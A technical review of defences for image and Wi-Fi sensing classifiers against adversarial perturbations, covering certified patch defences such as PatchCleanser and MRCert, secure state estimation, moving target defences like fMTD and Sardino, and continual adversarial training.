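In Wi-Fi sensing, the $\ell_2$ norm has a physical meaning because its square is the signal's energy. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used this in their Wi-Fi evaluation, setting the attacker's limit as a ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy. At 20 decibels the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's energy, and at 10 decibels it has a tenth.

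In the version posted in November 2025, they compared three compact models with three larger ones on three data sets, two of human activities and one of the gaits of 14 people. Adversarial training worked well for the larger models. Their average F1, a score that balances false detections against misses, was 97.6% to 98.4% on clean data and 84.2% to 91.2% under 20-decibel attacks. The compact models scored 75.4% to 95.0% on clean data and 59.5% to 76.3% under attack.

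A later revision, which favoured simple designs as noted earlier, covered five model families and four data sets and compared adversarial training with randomised smoothing. The first version had found the compact models more vulnerable. Those models all shared a network that compresses the input, which may explain their weakness, so size alone seems a poor guide to vulnerability.

In the revision, smoothing's certified accuracy was higher than its accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so it can't exceed accuracy under attack for the same attacker, and the two figures probably describe very different attackers. The certified radius was about 0.5 to 0.6. A reading in UT-HAR, one of the data sets, has 22,500 values, and with the standardisation used in the first version, its norm is typically about 150. A 10-decibel attacker can then add a perturbation with a norm of about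 47, roughly 80 times the certified radius. Even at 40 decibels, where attacks on undefended models rarely succeeded, the norm would be 1.5. The certified figure therefore shows resistance only to an attacker weaker than any in the tests, and gives a developer no reason to prefer smoothing to adversarial training.

### Two rounds of masking

Patch certificates allow much larger changes, but only in one place, usually a small square that the attacker can put anywhere in the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against such patches by covering parts of the image and checking whether the label changes.

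The defender first needs a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the masks are $m$ pixels wide and each starts $s$ pixels after the last, one of them will fully cover any patch up to $m - s + 1$ pixels wide. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the image's area), six mask positions along each side, 33 pixels apart, require masks 64 pixels wide. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

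The defence then works like this:

1. Apply each mask to the image separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the majority label and set aside every mask that gave a different one.
3. For each mask set aside, keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify again. If all these labels agree with the label from the first mask alone, return it. Otherwise, discard that mask.
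4. If no label survives, return the majority label from the first round.

The proof requires one condition: the model must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian, the condition holds, and an attacker adds a patch to make the defence return "background". The attacker would have to succeed at one of three points, and each is impossible:

- In the first round, all the labels would have to be "background". But one mask covers the patch, and the model then sees only clean pixels and answers "pedestrian".
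- In the second round, a first mask that leaves the patch visible might give "background". For the defence to return that label, all the second masks would have to agree with it. One of them covers the patch and gives "pedestrian", so the defence discards the label.
- The defence might fall back on a majority of "background". But then the mask that covers the patch was in the minority, and the defence has tested it in the second round. With the patch hidden, every second mask gives "pedestrian", so the defence has already returned "pedestrian".

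The proof holds for any pixels in the patch. An attacker could put a small screen in the scene and show a different picture in every frame, and the proof would still apply to each frame whose clean version meets the condition. It also holds even if the attacker knows the model, the masks and the algorithm.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images because they relied on networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, although it helps to accustom the classifier to masks first. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that PatchCleanser does this by fine-tuning the model on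 images with squares blanked out.

### Patch certificates in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches, with 84.5% accuracy on clean images. The defence uses a single round of masking, in which the masks overlap so that a chosen number of them, $k$, cover any possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

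The four theorems in *CertMask* show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the vote then returns the right label. Suppose six of 36 masks cover the patch, and the classifier labels those six masked images correctly. An attacker might find a patch for which the classifier labels one more masked image correctly and the other 29 "background". No label then appears exactly six times, so the vote returns "background". An attacker may not be able to do this on a particular image, but a certificate has to rule it out. Until someone proves that the vote returns the right label, 62.1% is the safer figure to quote for this kind of defence.

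Other work certifies different properties. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, such as a street with a car and a cyclist. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies predictions made up of a model's $k$ highest-ranked labels. HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), certifies detection, so a patched image may trigger a warning instead of getting the right label. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it certified 70.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier detectors tested. But a warning is less useful than a correct label, because an attacker who can trigger warnings at will can stop a driverless car from working.

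The certificates also had an important gap after deployment. Xiang and colleagues certify labelled, clean test images, which shows how often the defence would withstand a patch, but a camera on the road receives images that may already contain one. A natural check is whether every doubly masked version of an image keeps the label of the unmasked image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an image was certified when clean and a patch then fools the model, the patched image always fails this check. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the unmasked image.

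*MRCert*, published in October 2026, closes this gap by looking for one mask after which the label stays the same under any three further masks. If it finds one, no additional patch can change the defence's answer. The proof assumes that the received image has at most one patch within the size limit. The clean image then differs from the received image by at most one patch, so the defender knows what answer the defence would have given the clean image without seeing it.

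For 2% patches on ImageNet, the results in per cent were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, clean image | Certified even after a patch is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 | none |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | none |
| Voting on strips | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

*PatchCURE* (2023) describes a successor to PatchCleanser that can also mask a network's internal features. The third defence splits the image into strips, classifies each one and counts the votes. Zhou and colleagues measured the last three defences with the same base model, so the PatchCleanser row is only roughly comparable to the other three.

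They also attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the area of a 2% patch. Among the images that fooled the undefended model, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1%, and PatchCURE did so for none. But PatchCURE gave the right label more often over the whole set (67.6% against 62.4%), and its lead grew to 13 points with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE is the better choice for someone who mainly wants correct labels, and MRCert for someone who needs to know which labels to rely on. MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set on one graphics card. That is about 2.4 seconds an image, over 70 times too slow for a camera at 30 frames a second.

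### Outvoting hostile sensors

Suppose three thermometers hang in a room at 20°C and an attacker can make one of them show any temperature. If the controller averages the readings, a false reading of 50°C moves the estimate to 30°C. If it takes the median, the middle of the three readings, the estimate stays at 20°C whatever the attacker does. If the other two thermometers show 19.8°C and 20.3°C, the median always stays within that range. If the attacker controls two thermometers, the guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker can set both to the same false temperature.

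Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this idea to systems that change over time. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and $y^{(t)}$ the readings of its $p$ sensors:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves, $C$ describes what each sensor measures, and $e^{(t)}$ is what the attacker adds. It is zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control and can take any value at any time for the others. Fawzi and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls at most $q$ sensors and that this set doesn't change during the estimation. They leave out control inputs, which don't affect the result if the defender knows them.

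The defender estimates the true state by finding the one that explains all the readings with the fewest attacked sensors. This works for any attack on $q$ sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings, at some time, on more than $2q$ sensors. If they differed on only $2q$ sensors, the attacker could control $q of them and make those give the readings that the false state would produce. The readings would then fit both states equally well, and no algorithm could tell which was true. So $q$ must be less than half of $p$, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of $A$ and $C$ reach this limit.

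On a real vehicle, a defence that picks the explanation requiring the fewest hostile sensors can fail even when fewer than half of the sensors are hostile. Take a vehicle moving at constant speed, with three position sensors and two speed sensors. Suppose an attacker controls two of the position sensors and adds 10 metres to both. The speed sensors can't help, because they give the same readings wherever the vehicle is. The true explanation requires two hostile sensors, but the false one, in which the vehicle really is 10 metres further on, requires only one, so the defender picks the false one. For the defence to work, the attacker must control fewer than half of the sensors that can tell the true state from the false one.

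Finding the smallest set of hostile sensors can also take too long, because the number of possible sets doubles with each sensor added. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suggest minimising the total size of the errors, which is much easier than minimising the number of hostile sensors. With one reading from each of the three thermometers, this gives the median. In some systems, the easier method may tolerate fewer hostile sensors than the exact one.

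Secure state estimation is attractive here mainly because it deals directly with disturbances that change from moment to moment. But its basic result assumes exact linear equations and no noise in the unattacked sensors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses the noisy case. The theory is better suited to estimating quantities such as position and speed than to deciding whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. An attacker who disturbs several sensors at once, or a new attack type that affects every camera of the same model, could also exceed the assumed limit on the number of attacked sensors.

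### When an attack leaves the set

The obvious objection is that attackers can use perturbations outside the stated set. A 20° shift of the camera's view changes the whole image, so no patch certificate covers it. A certificate for one patch doesn't cover two, and Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the strip-voting defence could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide. A model with separate certificates against patches and small pixel changes has no guarantee against an attacker who combines them. A certificate therefore protects against unforeseen attacks only if they fall inside the set the defender chose.

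Supporters reply that the defender can choose the set from physical limits instead of known attacks. Suppose a defender expects stickers up to 30 centimetres wide, and the car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A 30-centimetre sticker is 15 pixels wide in the image at 20 metres and 30 pixels wide at 10 metres. A certificate for patches up to 32 pixels wide would cover any design on the sticker until the car is about 9.4 metres away, so the car needs to have made its decision by then. Fawzi and colleagues mention two similar refinements but don't pursue them. The defender could rule out physically impossible states, and could limit the attacker's energy.

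Gopalakrishnan and Hailes give the most striking evidence for using physical limits. They required perturbations to behave like real Wi-Fi signals, with changes that were smooth over time and correlated across neighbouring frequencies and nearby antennas. They also penalised perturbed data that looked statistically different from clean data. White-box attacks by projected gradient descent succeeded 34% to 57% of the time on average, depending on the data set, without these requirements and at most 1% of the time with them. Universal perturbations succeeded 48.3% of the time without any requirements and 22.4% when they had to preserve the signal's natural correlations. The rate fell to 0.8% only when the attack also averaged its updates over batches of readings, which is not a physical limit.

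Even the lowest rates show only that a particular search failed, not that no feasible attack exists. The physical requirements on the attack may have excluded signals that an attacker could send, or the search may have missed harmful signals that met them. A certificate covering every signal that meets the requirements would settle the second possibility but not the first. Cao and colleagues designed their Wi-Fi perturbations to pass through a real radio channel and still reported large losses of accuracy.

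The pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras shows how much a defence depends on the chosen set of perturbations. A designer could assume that the light corrupts at most one of three exposures, correct for their different lengths, and take the median wherever their brightness ranges overlap. Under that assumption, the defence would work for any pattern of light, for the same reason as with the three thermometers. But before September 2026 few designers would have considered that an attacker could corrupt exposures one at a time, and a light timed to reach two of the three would break the assumption.

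## The view that the deployed model should differ between devices and change over time

A carmaker usually puts the same neural network into every car of a given model, whether or not it has trained or certified that network against attacks. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, argue that attackers have too much time because the network stays fixed until the next software upgrade. An attacker can buy one car, extract the network from its memory and study it for months. Any perturbation that works on that car also works on all the others.

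They propose a moving target defence, which keeps changing the deployed model so that an attacker can't prepare against a fixed one. Their design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. The attacker may have the factory model, the training data and a full description of the defence. The key is a series of random numbers that each car generates after leaving the factory.

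### How fMTD works

The defence is called fMTD, for "fork moving target defence", because every new model branches off from the factory one:

1. The car copies the factory model and adds random noise to its parameters. If the weights in a layer run from −0.5 to 0.4 and the noise setting is 0.2, each weight shifts by a random amount between −0.10 and 0.08.
2. The car retrains the noisy copy on stored images until its accuracy on a separate validation set has stopped improving for five passes through the data.
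3. It repeats this to make, by default, 20 copies. An electric car could do so while charging overnight, replacing the oldest copies first.
4. To classify a road sign, the car runs three copies chosen at random. If enough of them agree, it accepts the majority label and stops.
5. If not, it runs the remaining copies one at a time, checking for agreement after each. If all 20 have run without enough agreement, it raises an alarm.
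6. After an alarm, the car either uses the majority label anyway or asks a person to classify the sign.

Starting from the factory model makes training up to four times faster. On CIFAR-10, a copy needed 11 passes at the lowest noise setting, compared with 44 for a model trained from scratch. Making 20 copies of a road-sign model took 45 minutes on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for running neural networks in vehicles and other machines.

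Stopping early saves time when the car is driving. With a 50% agreement threshold, the Jetson ran an average of 3.08 copies per image and took about a fifth of the time needed for all 20. When all the copies had to agree, it ran an average of 8.37 and took about half the time. But under that stricter rule, if even one copy disagrees, the car has to run all 20, so a perturbed sign may well take the longest to classify. *Two is Better than One* (2025) makes a similar saving with a compact ensemble (a group of models that decide together) that adds models only while its prediction remains uncertain.

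### What the tests found

Song and colleagues tested fMTD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German collection of more than 50,000 road-sign images in 43 classes. They built perturbations against the factory model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. All the perturbations fooled the factory model, but only 6.7% on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on road signs fooled a single new model with the same design.

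Replacing the factory model with one new model would therefore stop most of these attacks, but the device would have no way to detect the rest. With several copies, it can detect an attack when the copies disagree. The detection rate rose from around 50% with three copies to over 90% with 20. Without human help, fMTD correctly labeled 98% of perturbed images on both CIFAR-10 and road signs at the higher noise settings. Its accuracy on clean road signs was about 97%, close to the factory model's.

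The 98% for CIFAR-10 is higher than the factory model's 79.6% accuracy on clean images, probably because the targeted attacks in the test all started from ten photographs, one per class. The result is good evidence about those perturbations but weaker evidence about CIFAR-10 images in general.

False alarms were also frequent. The strictest setting flagged more than 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images. On road signs, a setting that flagged 4% of clean images stopped nearly all attacks, provided that a person classified every flagged sign correctly. A driver at motorway speed may not have time to do this.

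### Why the copies have to fail differently

Suppose a perturbation fools each of five copies with a probability of 12%, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are fooled, and the probability of this is at most

$$10(0.12)^3(0.88)^2 + 5(0.12)^4(0.88) + (0.12)^5 \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4%. If the five copies always fail together, the majority is wrong 12% of the time, so five copies are no better than one. The alarm also stays silent if they all give the same wrong label.

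Adding copies may not help in cases between these two extremes. Suppose one perturbation in ten fools each copy with a probability of 80%, and the other nine fool each copy with a probability of 4.4%. Each copy still fails about 12% of the time, but the majority of five copies is wrong 9.5% of the time, and the majority of 21 is wrong 10% of the time. If the 21 copies failed independently, their majority would be wrong less than 0.001% of the time.

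The fMTD measurements suggest that failures cluster. When Song and colleagues gave perturbed images to 20 separately trained models, all 20 gave the same label for 49% of the images, and that label was almost always right. If each model had failed independently at the rates measured for a single new model, all 20 would have been right on only about one image in six. Many perturbations therefore fooled none of the models, and the failures were concentrated in the rest.

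Retraining from the factory model makes this problem worse. On MNIST, models trained from scratch stopped nearly all attacks, while the retrained copies stopped noticeably fewer because perturbations transferred to them more easily. Retraining cuts training time to a quarter but makes the models somewhat less diverse.

### Morphence

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, try to make the copies more diverse. They also add noise to a base model, but then retrain each copy on differently rotated or shifted images and adversarially train only some of them. For each input, Morphence returns the answer of the most confident copy. After a fixed number of inputs (1,000 in the tests), it replaces all ten models with another pool prepared in advance.

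On CIFAR-10, with nine of the ten copies adversarially trained, accuracy in per cent was:

| Attack | One adversarially trained model | Morphence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| One-step gradient attack | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 40.9 |
| Repeated queries | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, built on an imitation of the target | 54.7 | 55.0 |

The large gain in the third row comes from an unequal test. The attacker could build perturbations directly on the single model, but for Morphence had to build them on its base model and hope they transferred. When the attacker had to imitate the target in both cases, as in the last row, Morphence's advantage almost disappeared. The gain in clean accuracy seems more reliable.

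Replacing the pool helped much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Amich and Eshete built perturbations by querying the first pool and then tried the successful ones on four later pools. About 13% still worked on MNIST, compared with about 79% on CIFAR-10.

The later *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) uses a detector to send unusual inputs to the adversarially trained copies and ordinary ones to the others. Beyond cameras, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) also uses a pool of models, combining their decisions to detect false measurements.

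### Sardino

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022), later work by the three fMTD researchers and a fourth, trains a HyperNet, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Given fresh random numbers, the HyperNet produces a new road-sign classifier in 0.1 milliseconds on the same Jetson computer, about 1.35 million times faster than retraining. These classifiers were 94.6% to 96.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for one trained normally.

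Sardino can therefore use a new ensemble for every camera frame. It estimates how many models, up to 100, the computer can run before the next frame arrives, and makes that many. During drives on busy roads in Singapore, it processed 30 frames a second, at an average of 33 milliseconds each. The drives did not test its resistance to attacks.

The argument for renewing the ensemble so frequently is that an attacker might steal the one in use. Song and colleagues found that such an attacker could fool it 52% of the time when the alarm was set for 1.1% false positives. An attacker who had only the training data and built perturbations on a separate model succeeded much less often. With about 2% false positives, Sardino withstood 97.5% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations and 88.2% of adversarial patches, compared with 25% and 68% for an adversarially trained model.

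These figures count every flagged sign as a success, assuming that a person then reads it correctly, whereas the adversarially trained model was scored without human help. The patches were also weak, fooling even the model used to make them on only 33.1% of images.

The HyperNet itself doesn't change, so an attacker who steals it can generate similar ensembles and build attacks against them. Song and colleagues tested an attack built on one such ensemble, and Sardino resisted it far better than an attack built on the exact ensemble in use. They didn't report an attack built on many such ensembles at once.

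### Different models on different devices

More simply, the manufacturer can make several variants of the model, install one in each product and leave it unchanged. In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) train a set of models together, penalizing them whenever a perturbation built for one model increases the error of another. With eight models, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 93.5%, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary model. Perturbations built against one model with projected gradient descent left the other seven with an average accuracy of 89.9%.

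The model under direct attack had almost no protection. An attacker who held several models could build one perturbation that defeated all of them, but in a set of four, an attack on three left the fourth with 96.9% accuracy. Eight variants would not protect a large fleet for long, because an attacker buying cars at random would need about 22 on average to collect them all.

Recent results for devices such as phones are less encouraging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, gave each device a model with altered weights and a different internal structure. Attacks built on one device still succeeded on others 45.5% of the time, or 80.0% if the attacker had the original model. In a separate comparison, plain retraining let through 56% to 70% of attacks, depending on their strength.

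In their fMTD study, Song, Yan and Tan also assumed that the attacker has the original model, but they reported transfer rates of only 7% to 17%. Their data, models and method of making copies were different, but their attacks probably explain much of the gap. They used the smallest perturbations that fooled the factory model, which only just cross its decision boundary. In their own CIFAR-10 measurements, larger perturbations transferred more often.

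### Attacks built on many copies

An attacker can succeed even more often by building one perturbation against many models at once. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested this on a classifier that identifies file types. Retraining the classifier with a different random seed cut the success rate of attacks from 90% to 35%. Attacks built on several substitute models recovered much of that drop.

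Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how the success rate grows with the number $T$ of substitute models, using up to 64 image classifiers. They found

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the circumstances. Each doubling of the number of models therefore adds about the same amount, until the rate nears 100%. The pattern also held for adversarially trained models and for DiffPure.

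fMTD could be especially exposed to this kind of attack. The theory behind the scaling law assumes that the substitute models are random draws from the same distribution as the target, which is only roughly true of public image classifiers. But an attacker who has fMTD's factory model, training data and instructions can make copies in the same way as the car does. As the number of copies grows, the attacker's perturbation should approach the best possible one against that whole family of models. The theory doesn't say how good the best one is. If the copies are diverse enough, it may still fail on most of them, but the tests of fMTD used perturbations built on the factory model alone and so can't settle this.

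Proponents reply that a moving target defense only has to make attacks harder. An attacker who copies one model can no longer be sure of fooling every car, and has to use more computation or a more visible perturbation. Song and colleagues also argue that anyone with enough physical access to extract a car's current models could sabotage the car directly.

### Testing a model that changes itself

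With fMTD, a fleet of a million cars would run 20 million different models, none of which an engineer has examined. The defenders propose that each car check new copies automatically and deploy one only if its accuracy on stored validation images meets the manufacturer's requirement. For Sardino, checking an ensemble of 100 models on 4,410 images took about 7.2 seconds. That is too slow to use a newly checked ensemble for every frame, but the car could still change ensembles that often, which leaves an attacker little time to steal and study each one.

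However, overall accuracy can hide failures on rare signs. Suppose 30 of the 4,410 images show a rare warning sign, and a new model misreads all of them. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. A separate accuracy requirement for each type of sign would reveal this failure, but even a perfect score on 30 images is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

Investigators also need to know which model was running when a car crashed. The defenders have a better answer here, because the car can store the random numbers used to generate each ensemble and recreate it later. For Sardino, this takes only 5.5 megabytes of storage an hour.

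### Attacks that don't depend on the model

Changing the model helps most against perturbations tuned to a particular model. The pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras does not need to be tuned this way. Every version of the model would receive the same dark image, and all would have been trained on the same data, so they might well fail together.

Disagreement between copies of the model can still expose some unfamiliar inputs, even when the defender has no description of the attack. In recorded road videos, a separate detector sometimes mistook mailboxes, shop signs and plants for traffic signs. Sardino flagged these mistakes better than a check on a single model's confidence did. But a phantom obstacle that looks like normal LiDAR data would be unlikely to make the copies disagree.

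## The view that defences should be updated as new attacks appear

A moving target defence keeps replacing the model, but it trains every replacement on the data the manufacturer had at the start. If a new attack type appears a year later, the latest replacement is no better prepared for it than the first model. In 2024, Dai and colleagues argued that defenders should use what they learn after deployment. They think it unlikely that any single model can resist all current and future attack types, because existing defences do so badly against their worst attack. They want defences to be resilient, which in security engineering means able to recover from a disruption. In face authentication, one of their examples, a new trick may let someone impersonate another person once, but it should not keep working for months.

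Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, also consider it unrealistic to design one defence against every attack type. They propose that a defence that updates itself should learn new attacks without forgetting old ones, learn from a few examples, use little memory and stay accurate on clean inputs. It should need only a few examples because they come from real attacks, and waiting to collect thousands would mean letting thousands of attacks happen.

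Wang and colleagues give their defender only a few correctly labelled perturbed images, whereas Dai and colleagues study continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns how each new attack works.

### Why an update can make a model forget

A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so new training can overwrite earlier learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy. The developer can penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, mix stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training (replay), or add new parameters for each task. All three involve a compromise, because a model that changes too little can't learn the new attack.

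A model can lose robustness even when an update is unrelated to attacks. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that a defended network easily lost its robustness on old data when it learned new classification tasks. A carmaker that teaches its cameras to recognise electric scooters might therefore make them easier to fool about pedestrians.

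Ru and colleagues restrict how the weights may change. If a layer multiplies the old inputs $X$ by its weights $W$, an update $\Delta W$ that satisfies $X\,\Delta W = 0$ leaves its outputs for those inputs unchanged. They add a similar condition on how sensitive those outputs are to small changes in the input, since attackers exploit that sensitivity. Meeting both conditions exactly could prevent any learning, so the method protects only the directions that matter most for the old data.

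Besides causing forgetting, an update can do harm through trade-offs between attack types, where learning to resist one attack makes the model more vulnerable to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* distinguishes these two problems. Replaying old attacks can prevent forgetting, but it can't remove a trade-off or help against attacks the defender has not yet seen.

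### Regularised continual robust training

The 2025 method by Dai and colleagues works like this:

1. Before deployment, the developer adversarially trains the model on the attack type already known, for 100 passes through the training data.
2. When a new attack type becomes known, the developer fine-tunes the deployed model for 10 passes. Each batch of images uses either the new attack or one chosen from all the known attacks.
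3. In both stages, the developer adds a penalty for how far the attack can move the logits.

In the version with replay, attacks that currently cause more errors come up more often. If the model's error is 30% under one attack and 50% under another, it trains on the second in about five batches out of eight. For each image $x$, with $h$ giving the logits and $S(x)$ the perturbation set of the chosen attack, the penalty is

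$$\lambda \max_{x' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2 .$$

This resembles the variation penalty in the section on training, but it measures the distance from the clean image instead of between two perturbed versions. To save time, the developer searches for the furthest $x'$ in a single step.

The penalty comes from a theorem about two attacks on the same model. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the model's average losses under attacks with perturbation sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, where $L_1$ is the larger. For $n$ randomly drawn images $x_i$, with high probability,

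$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x' \in S_1(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2 + \max_{x' \in S_2(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big) + D .$$

$M$ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, and $D$ allows for sampling error. With 10,000 images, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, $D$ is about 0.014.

The proof compares three versions of each image: the clean one and the worst one under each attack. If the logits of both perturbed versions are close to those of the clean image, they are also close to each other, so the two versions have similar losses. This limits forgetting. If neither StAdv, which warps images, nor the older $\ell_2$ attack can move the logits far, a model fine-tuned to a low loss under StAdv can't have a much higher loss under the $\ell_2$ attack. Unlike the earlier result on variation, the theorem does not require one perturbation set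 to contain the other.

However, the bound can be loose. Suppose one attack can move the pedestrian image's logits of 2 and 1 by 0.5, and the other can move them by 0.3. For cross-entropy, $M$ is at most 1.41, so the bound allows the two losses to differ by 1.13. But moving the logits by 0.5 in the worst direction raises the loss only from 0.31 to 0.56.

The theorem also does not directly address forgetting, which is a difference between the model before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory compares attacks on a single model. If the developer fine-tunes only on StAdv, the penalty limits only the StAdv term. The term for the $\ell_2$ attack starts small because of the initial training, but it could grow during the update.

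### The four-attack sequence

Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a model that first learned to resist $\ell_2$ attacks and then met StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor, the attack that shifts colours. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, it fell from 69.84% to 62.22%. Union accuracy over the attacks known so far, in per cent, went as follows:

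| Latest attack | New attack only | New attack only, with penalty | Replay | Replay, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ (initial training) | 69.70 | 69.84 | 69.70 | 69.84 |
| StAdv | 41.05 | 55.04 | 48.13 | 55.83 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7.95 | 36.66 | 28.96 | 35.68 |
| ReColor | 2.49 | 19.20 | 29.44 | 34.92 |

The penalty alone prevented most of the damage for the first two updates, but by the third the model also needed replay. This is good evidence that both help. The penalty adds only about an hour to each update.

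Whether the method beats retraining from scratch is less clear:

| Training on all four attacks | Clean | Average | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, maximum loss | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| From scratch, average loss | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.55 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 |
| In sequence, maximum loss, no penalty | 83.64 | 57.71 | 36.02 | 26.75 |
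| In sequence, replay with penalty | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.86 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first and last rows, where the sequential method loses 2.5 points of union accuracy but takes less than half the time. In the fourth row, fine-tuning on whichever known attack gave the highest loss for each image, without any penalty, took the same total time and ended with slightly higher union accuracy. But its last update took 8.45 hours, compared with 3.35 for replay with the penalty. The length of the last update matters more than the total to a defender who has just learned of an attack. A defender who retrained from scratch on the maximum loss would then need the full 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

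Most of the penalty's benefit came before any update. After initial training on $\ell_2$ attacks alone, the model with the penalty had 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks, compared with 1.24% without it. Three rounds of updates raised this by less than four percentage points. The StAdv update temporarily halved it, to 15.29%, because accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. The defender had not yet encountered that attack, so it had no examples of it to replay. An update can therefore make a system more vulnerable to the next attack.

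The twelve-attack test mentioned earlier, which adds the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA to these four, shows how little protection a defender has before learning about new attacks. Without a penalty, union accuracy was 0.10% after $\ell_2$ training and 1.31% after $\ell_\infty$ training. The logit penalty raised these figures to 5.94% and 5.52%. The best result, 8.36%, came from a penalty that takes less compute because it uses random noise instead of an attack. Dai and colleagues found that the noise penalty harmed many models during fine-tuning, so it suits only the initial training. Their longest sequences had four attacks, and union accuracy after updates on all twelve is unknown.

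### Continual Adversarial Defense

The defence by Wang and colleagues, called CAD, leaves the original model in place and runs a second model beside it. The second model specialises in perturbed images:

1. Before deployment, the developer trains the second model on images perturbed by projected gradient descent. Training also keeps each class compact in the model's feature space, which leaves room for classes to be added later.
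2. When a new attack appears, the defender collects ten labelled examples per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. It discards any that the model already classifies correctly.
3. The defender adds a new set of classes for this attack. If class 3 is "cat", a cat perturbed by the second new attack belongs to class 23. The defender trains the part of the classifier that handles the new classes and leaves the feature extractor alone.
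4. For each class under each attack, the defender stores one prototype, the average of the examples' features. Later updates replay these prototypes, so the defender does not have to keep the images.
5. A small third network looks at each incoming image and decides how much weight to give the original model and the second model.

To get the final label, the system ignores which attack the class belongs to. Class 23 and class 3 both mean "cat", because both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 10.

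On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CAD's accuracy was between 81.9% and 83.7% on nine attacks that arrived one after another. Its accuracy on clean images was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the original model and 78.8% for the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. This high clean accuracy depends on the combination with the original model. In a shorter test on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.8% with the combination and 55.9% without it. Removing the prototypes in the same test lowered average accuracy over four attacks from 85.3% to 78.5%.

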